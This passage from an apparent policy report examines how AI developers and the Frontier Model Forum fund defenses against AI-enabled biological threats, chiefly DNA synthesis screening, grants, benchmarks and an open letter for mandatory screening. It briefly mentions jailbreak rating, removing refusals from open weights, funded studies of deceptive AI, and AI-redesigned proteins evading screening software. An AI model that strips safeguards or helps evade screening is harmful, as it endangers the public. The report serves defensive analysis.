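Researchers could learn more by comparing how quickly organizations with and without their own model contain break-ins. They would have to account for companies able to run a model usually having better security staff too. They would also need data on attacks that open models made possible. If SAFE goes ahead, it could collect both kinds of data, provided that the reports record which model each side used. That will often be hard to find out. Hugging Face had a detailed log but still did not know which model the attacker had used when it published its first account.

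## Funding records of the Frontier Model Forum

Grants are better documented than break-ins because funders usually announce who received money and for what purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body that helped pay for the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, publishes such announcements for research that several AI developers fund together. These announcements are a good place to check whether any of that money has gone to defenses outside an AI model.

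### Who belongs to the FMF

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the FMF's announcement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke of "identifying and sharing best practices" with the other companies. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, named the same six members in June 2026 when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

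Four of the ten developers covered here are therefore members: Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not members, so the FMF includes none of the Chinese companies whose open-weight models are among the strongest.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) sets conditions for joining, so a company's absence doesn't prove a lack of interest. According to the FMF's *Membership*, a member must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and disclose how it assesses and reduces those risks. It must also have a process that could delay or stop a release, and promise to support the FMF financially for at least three years. Meta's promise runs until at least May 2027.

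Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. If the six member companies had paid equal fees in 2025, each would have paid about $500,000.

### Biology and cybersecurity workstreams

The FMF organizes its work into workstreams, groups of experts from inside and outside the member companies who meet to agree on good practice. By May 2025, the biology workstream had published three short papers, called issue briefs. One classifies the tests that developers use to measure a model's biological abilities. Another proposes which test results developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The third describes when a model's biological abilities call for closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

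These papers help a developer decide how to handle its own model. A DNA supplier could learn from the third paper what the industry considers a dangerous model, but none of these topics covers how to check an order.

The cybersecurity workstream has paid more attention to outside defenders. In November 2024 it published a brief for security professionals considering AI for defense. Its largest recent product, however, addresses a problem of closed models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which invites comments until December 21, 2026, presents a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Raters score what new abilities the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A company can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. But someone who has the weights and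 has trained away the refusals does not need a jailbreak, so the ratings do little to limit misuse of open-weight models. Representatives of every member except Meta praised the framework in the announcement, but Meta's absence is weak evidence of its position, since it may simply not have sent a statement.

Meserole said more about defense to the House subcommittee. He thought small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed, because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled criminals once ignored. He wanted defenders to use advanced models first, to find flaws, write and test patches, and sort through security alerts. The defensive programs he cited came from individual Forum members: Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and a Microsoft system for finding flaws.

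He also warned that a model distilled from a rival's without permission gains its abilities but not its safeguards, and that criminals can use the copy freely once someone publishes its weights. His warning did not extend to open weights in general, which a body that includes Meta would have had trouble opposing.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. Participation is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information:

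- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including details of who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that member companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the FMF had used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The FMF named no DNA supplier or screening organization as a recipient. It planned to extend the exchange to outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to build further channels to industry and governments as needed.

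Suppose a member discovers that its model can disguise a toxin's sequence well enough to get past suppliers' screening software. This counts as a capability of concern, so the member can tell the other five companies under the agreement, and they can then test their own models for the same ability and train them to refuse. The agreement doesn't set up a way to tell the people who maintain the software, who could fix the gap for everybody. A member is free to contact them directly, and several companies do deal with screening groups.

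Such a link matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove their refusals. The FMF intends to share with the wider safety community some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Including the makers of screening software in that group would be a real contribution to an outside defense and would probably cost very little.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) main source of grants. Its founders set it up in October 2023 to pay independent researchers who study the most advanced models. The FMF's *AI Safety Fund* puts its size at more than $10 million, and the FMF's annual report puts it at $12 million.

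The money came from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations). Published totals don't separate the companies' contributions from the philanthropists', so the companies' share could be well below $12 million.

Neither the fund's page nor the annual report, which came out a year and a half after Meta joined, lists Meta as a funder. The simplest explanation is that Meta has not paid into the fund. But Meta has paid membership fees, and the FMF also makes grants directly, so some of Meta's money may have helped pay for the biology trial.

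The Meridian Institute, a non-profit independent of the developers, ran the AISF at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it invited particular researchers in 2024 to apply for first-round grants to work on ways of testing what advanced models can do. Twelve recipients received a total of $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each.

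For the second round, Meridian published open calls in biosecurity, cybersecurity, and two other fields. The deadline for biosecurity applications was January 20, 2025. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the FMF began to manage the fund itself. That November, the FMF awarded the grants, totaling more than $5.2 million, to eleven recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The average award was about $473,000.

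The change of manager also brought the fund closer to the companies that paid for it. Meridian promised in its call for proposals not to hold criticism of the funders against applicants. The FMF may well keep that promise, but its board consists of representatives of the member companies, so researchers now depend more on the industry's good faith.

The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before running costs. As of August 2026, the fund's page listed only two rounds. The FMF says it will spend the remaining money on narrow research projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. A project to keep screening software up to date against AI-designed proteins could plausibly qualify, since the software's makers have to repeat that work as AI design tools improve.

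### What the biosecurity grants paid for

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, lists six example topics. Four are about measuring whether models can help someone hide the making of a weapon, operate specialized biology software, assist with harmful research, or get around the controls on dangerous pathogens. The other two are about changing the models, either by removing hazardous knowledge from their weights or by building hard-to-remove safeguards into open-weight models.

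The list of topics did not include screening of DNA orders. The call welcomed other relevant topics, but every project had to focus on advanced AI models, their applications or related tools. A project to improve a DNA supplier's ordinary screening program would have been hard to fit within that requirement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists all 11 second-round recipients and their project titles. The annual report also describes two earlier biosecurity grants, which must come from the first round because the recipients had finished the work by June 2025. The table sorts six grants by whether they mainly measure what models can do or could strengthen an outside defense.

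| Recipient | Project | Round | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test | First | Measuring models |
| Nemesys Insights | Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation | First | Measuring models |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | Second | Measuring models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Second | Measuring models |
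| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Second | Measuring models |
| California Institute of Technology | BioSentinel, AI-driven detection of "protein mimetic" threats | Second | Possibly an outside defense |

The second-round grants were categorized from their titles. The titles of FutureHouse's and SecureBio's grants don't mention biology, but FutureHouse made a widely used test of laboratory procedures and SecureBio works on pandemic prevention. The other ten first-round grants went to evaluations of biological safety, dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior by AI, so some may also belong in the table, probably under measurement.

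BioSentinel is the most interesting entry for DNA screening. A protein mimetic imitates another protein's shape or function but may have quite a different sequence. A good detector of mimetics might catch some of the AI-redesigned proteins that got past screening software in the 2025 *Science* study. But suppliers would benefit only if the researchers turned the detector into a tool suppliers could afford to run, and the fund limited projects to one year.

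The call capped each budget at $600,000, so BioSentinel received at most 5% of the $12 million total if the fund kept to that cap.

None of the 11 project titles in the second round mentions open-weight models or the two topics in the biosecurity call most relevant to open releases, which were removing hazardous knowledge and making safeguards harder to strip out. One or two projects may still touch on these subjects, such as FAR.AI's study of what it calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models.

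In cybersecurity, Morgan State University is comparing how people perform security work with and without AI tools, which could help an organization decide whether to buy the tools. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the hacking risk from agents that can operate a computer. Neither project pays maintainers to fix flaws or users to install patches.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

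SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the fund's best-known result. Textbooks describe how to grow a virus, but experiments often fail for reasons the textbooks leave out. The VCT measures whether an AI model can recognize these problems as an experienced colleague would.

It consists of 322 questions by expert virologists about practical laboratory problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Many include original photographs or micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope). The methods are dual-use, meaning that researchers need them for vaccines and other legitimate work, but someone intending harm could need them too. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio keeps them out of general circulation but gives access to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

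In *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*, Chow reported for TIME in 2025 that virologists with doctorates scored 22.1% on the test on average, and that leading AI models did better. The result attracted attention because the test covers practical skill, which many people had expected AI to acquire later than book knowledge.

Developers, including some that did not pay for the test, now use it or similar questions from SecureBio:

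- In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio that its models had not seen in training. Every model it tested scored above the human average of 40%, and the closed model o3 scored highest.
- Meta ran 101 text-only questions from the VCT on Code World Model, a model for programming. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it did about as well as the human experts, and no better than other open models.
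- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses only the text questions, on which experts scored 21.1%.
- xAI, which is not an FMF member, includes the VCT among the tests in its safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. The human average was 40% on OpenAI's question set and about 22% on the VCT. The Beam report lists 279 questions in the full test, while the FMF lists 322. A score on only the text questions also excludes the questions with photographs.

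The Meta example shows how a shared test helps a developer that publishes weights. By marginal-risk reasoning, a score no higher than those of other open models supports publication. Meta was able to use a test that its competitors and several foundations had paid for. This was one of the fund's aims, and a common test is more useful when everyone takes it, but Meta therefore received more from this grant than it is known to have given.

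A VCT score is also only a partial measure of danger. The Beam report notes that the test covers relevant knowledge but not the whole path to misuse. Hong and colleagues add that a benchmark can't show whether beginners would know what to ask or could follow the advice in the lab. The FMF helped pay for both the VCT, which had a worrying result, and their trial of 153 beginners, which made that result somewhat less worrying. This reflects well on its choice of research. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of which biology questions models refuse, points out that such trials are too slow and expensive to replace tests like the VCT. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model but can't repeat a trial of that size each time.

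The VCT examines AI models, so a DNA supplier can't build it into its ordering system. A high score is a reason for suppliers to expect more capable customers, including a few dangerous ones, and legislators could take it as a reason to require screening. These are real benefits, but somebody else still has to pay for the screening.

### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights, which received the other biosecurity grant described in the annual report, did similar work on bacteria. It produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help with a bacterial weapon, and organized them by the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete. A developer can then see which step its model helps with most and work on that one first. A single overall score would not show this.

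Three papers from December 2025 describe the project. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides the threat into tasks and questions. The second paper, also led by Ackerman (2025), covers how the prompts were written, and *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses the finished set. The FMF withheld the prompts until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would help an attacker.

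The division into steps could also be useful outside AI companies. If models helped a great deal with planning but little with obtaining materials, governments would have a good reason to concentrate their controls on materials. Developers would have to share their results for each step with the people who run those controls, but the FMF's guidance recommends keeping some test results within trusted circles.

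### The July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to the subject of outside defenses in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief of July 31, 2026. The brief covers agents that can operate specialized biology software, such as programs that design proteins. It describes the dangers that agents could let untrained people use software that until now required an expert, and that they could help experts do things that were previously impractical.

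Developers can limit what an agent does on their own service by restricting access, keeping logs and requiring a person to approve risky steps. But the FMF argues that protections inside the biology software are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It adds that open-weight models could make these concerns worse, since people can modify the models and connect them to other tools.

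It therefore recommends "societal safeguards such as DNA synthesis screening", and cites the open letter asking US legislators to make screening mandatory. It also cites recent tests in which upgraded screening software caught some sequences that had been rewritten by AI or split into fragments. It argues that screening methods have to keep adapting as AI design improves.

The FMF, whose members include Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has publicly accepted screening as part of the response to risks from AI, but the brief does not commit any of them to paying for it. The brief's plans for future work cover better tests, research on how agents use tools, new forms of monitoring, and closer coordination between developers, governments and researchers. Coordination could lead to support for screening organizations, but it is the vaguest of the four plans.

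### The fund beside Meta's other spending

The AISF's $12 million is useful to academic researchers but very small for the companies involved. Meta reported capital spending of about $72 billion for 2025, much of it on data centers and their computers. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the fund in about an hour and a half. Google and Microsoft, which did pay into the fund, also spend tens of billions of dollars a year on such equipment.

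The $1 billion community fund that Meta announced with Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay is a closer comparison, because Meta is giving that money away. If Meta set aside about 1.2% of it for biosecurity, it would match everything that four AI companies and their philanthropic partners put into the AISF.

| Item | Amount | Compared with the AISF |
|---|---|---|
| AISF, all funders, since 2023 | $12 million | 1 |
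| FMF's operating revenue, fiscal year 2025 | $3 million | 0.25 |
| Meta's community fund | $1 billion | 83 |
| Meta's capital spending, 2025 | about $72 billion | 6,000 |

These ratios show that the companies could afford to give much more, but not how much they should give. Meta expects its data centers to earn money, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the towns around them. The need for biosecurity money also does not grow with a company's spending on computers. Because the field has so few toolmakers, a few million dollars for expert review and software updates might achieve more than the ratios suggest.

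### What grant records leave out

The largest omission is probably staff time. Experts from the member companies attend the workstreams, help write the briefs and answer researchers' questions, but none of this appears as a grant. Lending the FMF two experienced biologists for a year could easily cost a company nearly as much as a typical AISF grant. Free computing power and access to unreleased models are also worth money to researchers, but funders don't always publish their value.

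Companies can also give without announcing it. A developer might pay a screening organization to test a product under a confidential contract, or an employee might donate privately. Meta's absence from the list of AISF funders therefore doesn't prove that it has given nothing to biosecurity. Its fees to the FMF are a small contribution. Individual companies' grants to screening groups would appear in other records.

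The AISF combines money from developers and philanthropists, so crediting all $12 million to the industry would overstate what the companies gave. The FMF's announcement of the second round gives no amounts for individual grants, so BioSentinel's share can only be estimated from the limit in the call for proposals.

An award is only the start of a project. Developers report scores on the VCT, which is a visible result. For BioSentinel, the equivalent would be a DNA supplier using the detector to check its orders.

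## Money, data and model access for DNA screening organizations

A detector such as BioSentinel can stop a dangerous order only after somebody builds it into software that DNA suppliers use. A few small organizations write these screening tools, agree on which sequences are dangerous and persuade companies to check their orders. Fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide that staff of the funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In a field this small, a single gift from an AI developer could make a large difference.

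### IBBIS and its free screening tool

IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, began work in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) raised the money for IBBIS's first operating costs from philanthropic donors. IBBIS maintains the Common Mechanism, or commec, a free and open-source program that checks DNA orders. Suppliers in the United States, the European Union and China use it.

In *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a request to donors on the website Manifund, a technical lead at IBBIS wrote that most of the organization's funding over the previous 12 months came from Sentinel Bio. In July 2025, Sentinel Bio granted $36,000, plus up to $175,000 to match what companies paid into the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), where suppliers, toolmakers and scientists work out which sequences a supplier should flag. The consortium has categorized more than 1.1 million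 sequences so far. IBBIS had claimed over 80% of the match, so if Sentinel Bio matched dollar for dollar, companies had paid in more than $140,000. Sentinel Bio made another grant in May 2026, but IBBIS had not published the amount.

The technical lead's account doesn't name any AI developers. One may still have contributed, because the account covers only the main funding sources and doesn't identify the companies that paid into the SBRC.

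Very little of Sentinel Bio's money pays for commec, since the grants mainly support the SBRC, policy work and international standards. Four people work on commec, some part-time. IBBIS had no full-time employee persuading suppliers to adopt it, and the technical lead estimated that fewer than 10 people in the world do such outreach. IBBIS first asked for $100,000 to hire someone for this work, then said it could use up to $265,000 for a salary, travel and meetings with suppliers in China, India, South Korea and Brazil.

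A later IBBIS update shows gradual progress. In one quarter, the number of organizations considering, testing or using commec grew by 21.43%, and the Chinese share rose from 10.71% to 17.65%. IBBIS published only percentages, but these fit an increase from 28 organizations to 34, and from 3 Chinese organizations to 6. The number of users grew by 25%, from what IBBIS calls a low base. For comparison, there are roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, according to IFP, and Zakaria and colleagues counted more than 700 suppliers of synthetic DNA.

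Adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact. Every organization highlighted in the update had met IBBIS staff in person, including a supplier in Latin America that now screens all its orders automatically. IBBIS therefore asked for help with travel, which would be a small expense for an AI company.

### SecureDNA, SecureBio and the suppliers' consortium

A group of life scientists, cryptographers and policy analysts came together in 2019 to build SecureDNA, an automated screening system that they planned to offer free worldwide. They wanted suppliers to check orders without learning which sequences the system looks for, because a list of the most dangerous ones could help an attacker. According to IFP, SecureDNA can check DNA as short as 30 bases with few false alarms.

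SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, mainly works on a different defense, finding new pathogens before they spread widely. Its detection team does this by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, while a separate team tests AI models. In *Building a three day early warning*, the detection team credits earlier support from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and announces a new grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI.

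Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium range from startups to multinational companies, and they pay for their own screening. An AI developer could help them mainly by making that screening cheaper.

Philanthropists provide much more money for biosecurity than the AI Safety Fund does. Coefficient Giving expected to direct over $100 million to the field in 2026, according to its *Request for proposals biosecurity*. That is about eight times the AI Safety Fund's total since 2023, although DNA screening is only one of many subjects the money could support. Sentinel Bio funds screening more directly. Besides IBBIS, it has supported tests of DNA suppliers and helped start Fourth Eon, a company that makes screening software. It also funded the biology trial by Hong and colleagues jointly with the Frontier Model Forum, as the forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*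 describes. Because Sentinel Bio supports so many of these projects, a change in its priorities could set back several at once. Money from AI developers would therefore be useful even if it only replaced some of Sentinel Bio's.

### How well screening works now

In 2010, the US government first recommended that DNA suppliers check both customers and sequences, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a later plan, supported by Sentinel Bio, to test how well suppliers do this. EBRC would approach suppliers in 2024 and 2025 as different kinds of customers, order sequences of varying risk, and study how the suppliers responded.

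The guide draws on an unpublished study that its team worked on with EBRC, and on evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024. It concludes that screening across the industry is inadequate to deter, stop or track a determined buyer. A public study from 2025 suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, but experts disputed its method. The guide's team also received a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome without being asked any questions. A short fragment is far from a working virus, and one order reveals little about the industry, but the supplier could have asked what the fragment was for.

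The researchers withheld the three studies to keep attackers from learning specific weaknesses or which suppliers screen. These are good reasons, but they leave outsiders unable to check how often screening fails. Sentinel Bio also funds the remedies, so its staff may be inclined to see the problem as serious. Suppliers and governments were extensively involved in developing the studies, which is some reassurance.

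Suppliers often can't measure their own performance either, because they lack tools for evaluating their screening systems (EBRC, *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening*). The 2024 US framework only required them to declare that they screened, and later tests showed that some suppliers that had made this declaration weren't screening well enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing benchmarks based on what a screening system can detect. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends basing enforceable rules on these benchmarks, which it describes as still maturing.

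Sentinel Bio worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to model how many DNA suppliers need to screen orders. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or get past one that does. If a supplier catches the order, it may report the attacker to the police, and otherwise the attacker may try again. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers barely helped, because the attacker could still easily find one that didn't screen. The benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%. This is partly why Sentinel Bio set a target of 80%.

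The target relies heavily on deterrence, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and each catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Someone who places a dangerous order with a random supplier is stopped 72% of the time, so 2.8 out of 10 such buyers would succeed on the first attempt. If half of the 10 don't order because they are unsure which suppliers screen, the number falls to 1.4. Some of the buyers who are stopped will try again unless the supplier reports them, so record-keeping also matters.

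The deterrence argument uses the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is reasonable, but car thieves steal often and can learn from each other's arrests, while nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. There is therefore little direct evidence for the model's deterrence probabilities.

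Better screening also depends on cost. Free tools have made it cheap to check a sequence, so most of the expense is now in checking the customer. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. On a $70 gene order, that would cut the cost of the check from about 20% of the price to less than 2%.

A free AI model may therefore be more useful to a DNA supplier than it first appears. With an open-weight model, a supplier could also check customers without sending their personal details or unpublished research to an outside company. Someone would still have to build and test the software around the model and keep a person available for doubtful cases.

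Suppliers could save more by sharing the results of customer checks. A researcher who orders from three companies now has to pass three separate checks. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that a researcher could earn once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI services. Developers of closed models could contribute directly because they already vet customers who ask for sensitive biology features, but developers could not vet people who run open-weight models privately.

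### Microsoft's work on AI-redesigned proteins

Microsoft made the clearest technical contribution of any AI developer. Its researchers worked with synthesis companies and IBBIS on the October 2025 *Science* study, in which AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software. The study used protein-design tools from around 2023. Stewart reports that the results suggested updated software could catch most of the disguised sequences.

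The screening failures were less dangerous than they might appear. IFP reports that in laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their biological function. A sequence that gets past screening but no longer works is of little use to an attacker. But protein-design tools are improving, so both the attack and the fix need regular retesting.

Microsoft contributed expertise and data that a screening organization with four people working on its tool could not easily have produced alone. The researchers shared the sensitive data under controlled access, so that toolmakers could test their software without the data becoming public.

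Microsoft's work strengthens DNA screening and is also relevant to openly available tools. Stewart cites an investigation by the research organizations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that rated 13 biological AI tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source. He adds that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. However, these tools are specialized programs, unlike the general language models that the ten developers publish.

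According to the guide, redesigned proteins are not yet the most pressing problem in screening, because a buyer who finds a supplier that doesn't screen has no need to disguise anything. Microsoft improved the checks at suppliers that already screen, but by this reasoning it is more urgent to persuade the others to start. Both kinds of work are necessary, but a research laboratory is much better suited to improving the checks.

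### OpenAI's model access for screening companies

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The program gives vetted groups that build defenses against biological threats free use of GPT-Rosalind, a closed model for biology research, and help launching their products. Groups anywhere in the world can apply.

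Fourth Eon, one of the first participants, makes software that tries to predict whether a sequence could have a dangerous function, even if it doesn't resemble a known pathogen. In OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, Fourth Eon co-founder Gary Abel said the company was "excited to test" the model in a system that analyzes sequences and writes detailed threat assessments. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that SecureDNA is also using GPT-Rosalind for screening.

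If the tests go well, a written assessment could reduce what suppliers spend on expert review. Abel's statement suggests Fourth Eon was at an early stage, so the launch can't show whether the model catches more dangerous orders or raises fewer false alarms. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder mentions a cash grant to Fourth Eon or SecureDNA.

A supplier that depends on a closed model can also lose access to it. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI can narrow or withdraw a group's trusted access as circumstances change. This is a sensible precaution with a powerful biology model, but a supplier has to screen orders every day. If its software relied on GPT-Rosalind, it would need a replacement ready in case OpenAI ended the free access. The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back once a supplier has downloaded it.

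Most of the other partners work on defenses other than DNA screening. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying medical treatments for new threats, and the vaccine organization CEPI is trying to develop vaccines faster. OpenAI's biodefense plan of June 2026 has five parts: access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measuring the results. In it, OpenAI mentions synthesis screening by name only once, as an example of the wider defenses that society needs, and gives no budget.

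### OpenAI's investments and its foundation's grants

In October 2025, OpenAI backed Valthos, a New York company building software to defend against biological attacks. Valthos had raised $30 million from OpenAI and the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Lux Capital, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks*. A month later, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which uses AI models and laboratory experiments to find new biological risks and develop defenses, as Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Both totals include other investors' money, so OpenAI's contributions were smaller.

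Unlike a grant maker, an investor owns part of the company and may profit from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, were also due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio because they had invested in the company it came from. OpenAI told Seetharaman that its executives took no part in approving the deal, and that the chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict of interest reviewed it. The investments may well produce useful defenses, but they are weaker evidence of generosity than gifts of the same size.

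The OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio's detection team a much larger sum, a $17.2 million grant, to get usable results three days after collecting a sample instead of fourteen. SecureBio will also sequence more material each week and collect nasal swabs in three more cities. SecureBio expects most of the speedup to come from better transport, automation and data processing, with little new research needed.

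If infections double every four days, an alarm raised 11 days earlier comes when about a seventh as many people are infected. The system also works whatever AI model an attacker used, so it counts as an outside defense. But it can raise the alarm only after a pathogen has begun to spread, while DNA screening can keep someone from making the pathogen.

SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models, so the grant raises a question about SecureBio's independence. Its detection and AI teams have separate leaders and budgets, and SecureBio says the grant places no limits on what it may publish about any company's models. These are good safeguards against direct pressure, but SecureBio may still hope for another grant, which is worth keeping in mind when reading its reports on OpenAI.

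A smaller project is an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI, which OpenAI will fund through a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The initiative was one of 14 recipients chosen from more than 400 applicants in August 2026, according to Scientific American. The rest of the round was mainly for research on AI's effects on the economy and society (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026). If makers of screening software can take part, the system could give AI developers a channel to them, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lacks.

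The OpenAI Foundation has promised at least $1 billion over a year for several causes, including AI resilience, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The SecureBio grant equals 1.7% of that amount.

| Contribution | Form | What it supports | Does it help check DNA orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with IBBIS and synthesis companies | Research and data | Screening software that recognizes redesigned proteins | Yes |
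| OpenAI to Fourth Eon and SecureDNA | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Better screening tools | Yes, if the tools improve |
| OpenAI in Red Queen Bio | Lead investor in a $15 million round | New biological defenses | Not directly |
| OpenAI in Valthos | One of several investors, $30 million in total | Defense software | Not directly |
| OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio | $17.2 million grant | Early detection of outbreaks | No |
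| OpenAI to the Nuclear Threat Initiative | Grant | Sharing warnings about biological threats | Only if screening groups take part |

The two contributions that clearly concern DNA orders are research and model access. The large sums of money go to other defenses.

### Which contributions are linked to open weights

OpenAI does not mention gpt-oss in its announcement of Rosalind Biodefense or in its biodefense plan. The program provides a closed model, and the plan is about biological threats and AI in general. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, likewise told Seetharaman that the startup investments were meant to increase "overall resilience".

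OpenAI's own safety ratings suggest that its closed models gave it more reason to support biological defenses than its open-weight models did. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" in biology. It rated the open-weight gpt-oss, published a month later, below that level. These contributions should therefore not count as compensation for publishing gpt-oss, although they also help defend against its misuse.

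Microsoft's study concerned protein-design tools, so it doesn't count as support for a particular release of an open-weight language model. The AI Safety Fund's grant for BioSentinel doesn't either.

Meta, Google, Nvidia, Mistral or a Chinese developer may also have helped a screening organization without publicizing it, so OpenAI may stand out in the table partly because it readily announces such projects.

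A developer could link a contribution to an open release cheaply. Z.ai, for example, already counts mandatory DNA checks among the defenses that can make publishing a model acceptable. About a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, more than in any other country, and IBBIS is seeking money to visit suppliers there. Its largest request, $265,000, would pay for outreach in China and three other countries. Z.ai could fund it and announce the gift when it publishes its next model.

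## Public support for mandatory DNA screening

IBBIS has to persuade DNA suppliers one at a time, and the median supplier takes seven months to adopt its tool. A single law requiring screening could reach every supplier that sells to American buyers. The leaders of several AI developers have publicly asked for one.

### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, posted an open letter asking legislators to make DNA screening mandatory. Quartz reported that FAI organized the letter with the Institute for Progress. The signatories want suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make them, to check every request for sequences of concern and verify the customer before shipping.

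The signatories also want suppliers to record orders and sequences. Investigators could use these records to trace a dangerous order to its source if it got past the first check, even if each piece had looked harmless on its own. The signatories called on Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider their own requirements in line with existing guidelines.

By December 2026, more than 120 people had signed. Four of the ten developers covered here are represented:

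- OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and researcher Boaz Barak. Two senior staff of the OpenAI Foundation also signed.
- Google: Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist of Google Cloud.
- Microsoft: Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.
- Meta: chief AI officer Alexandr Wang.

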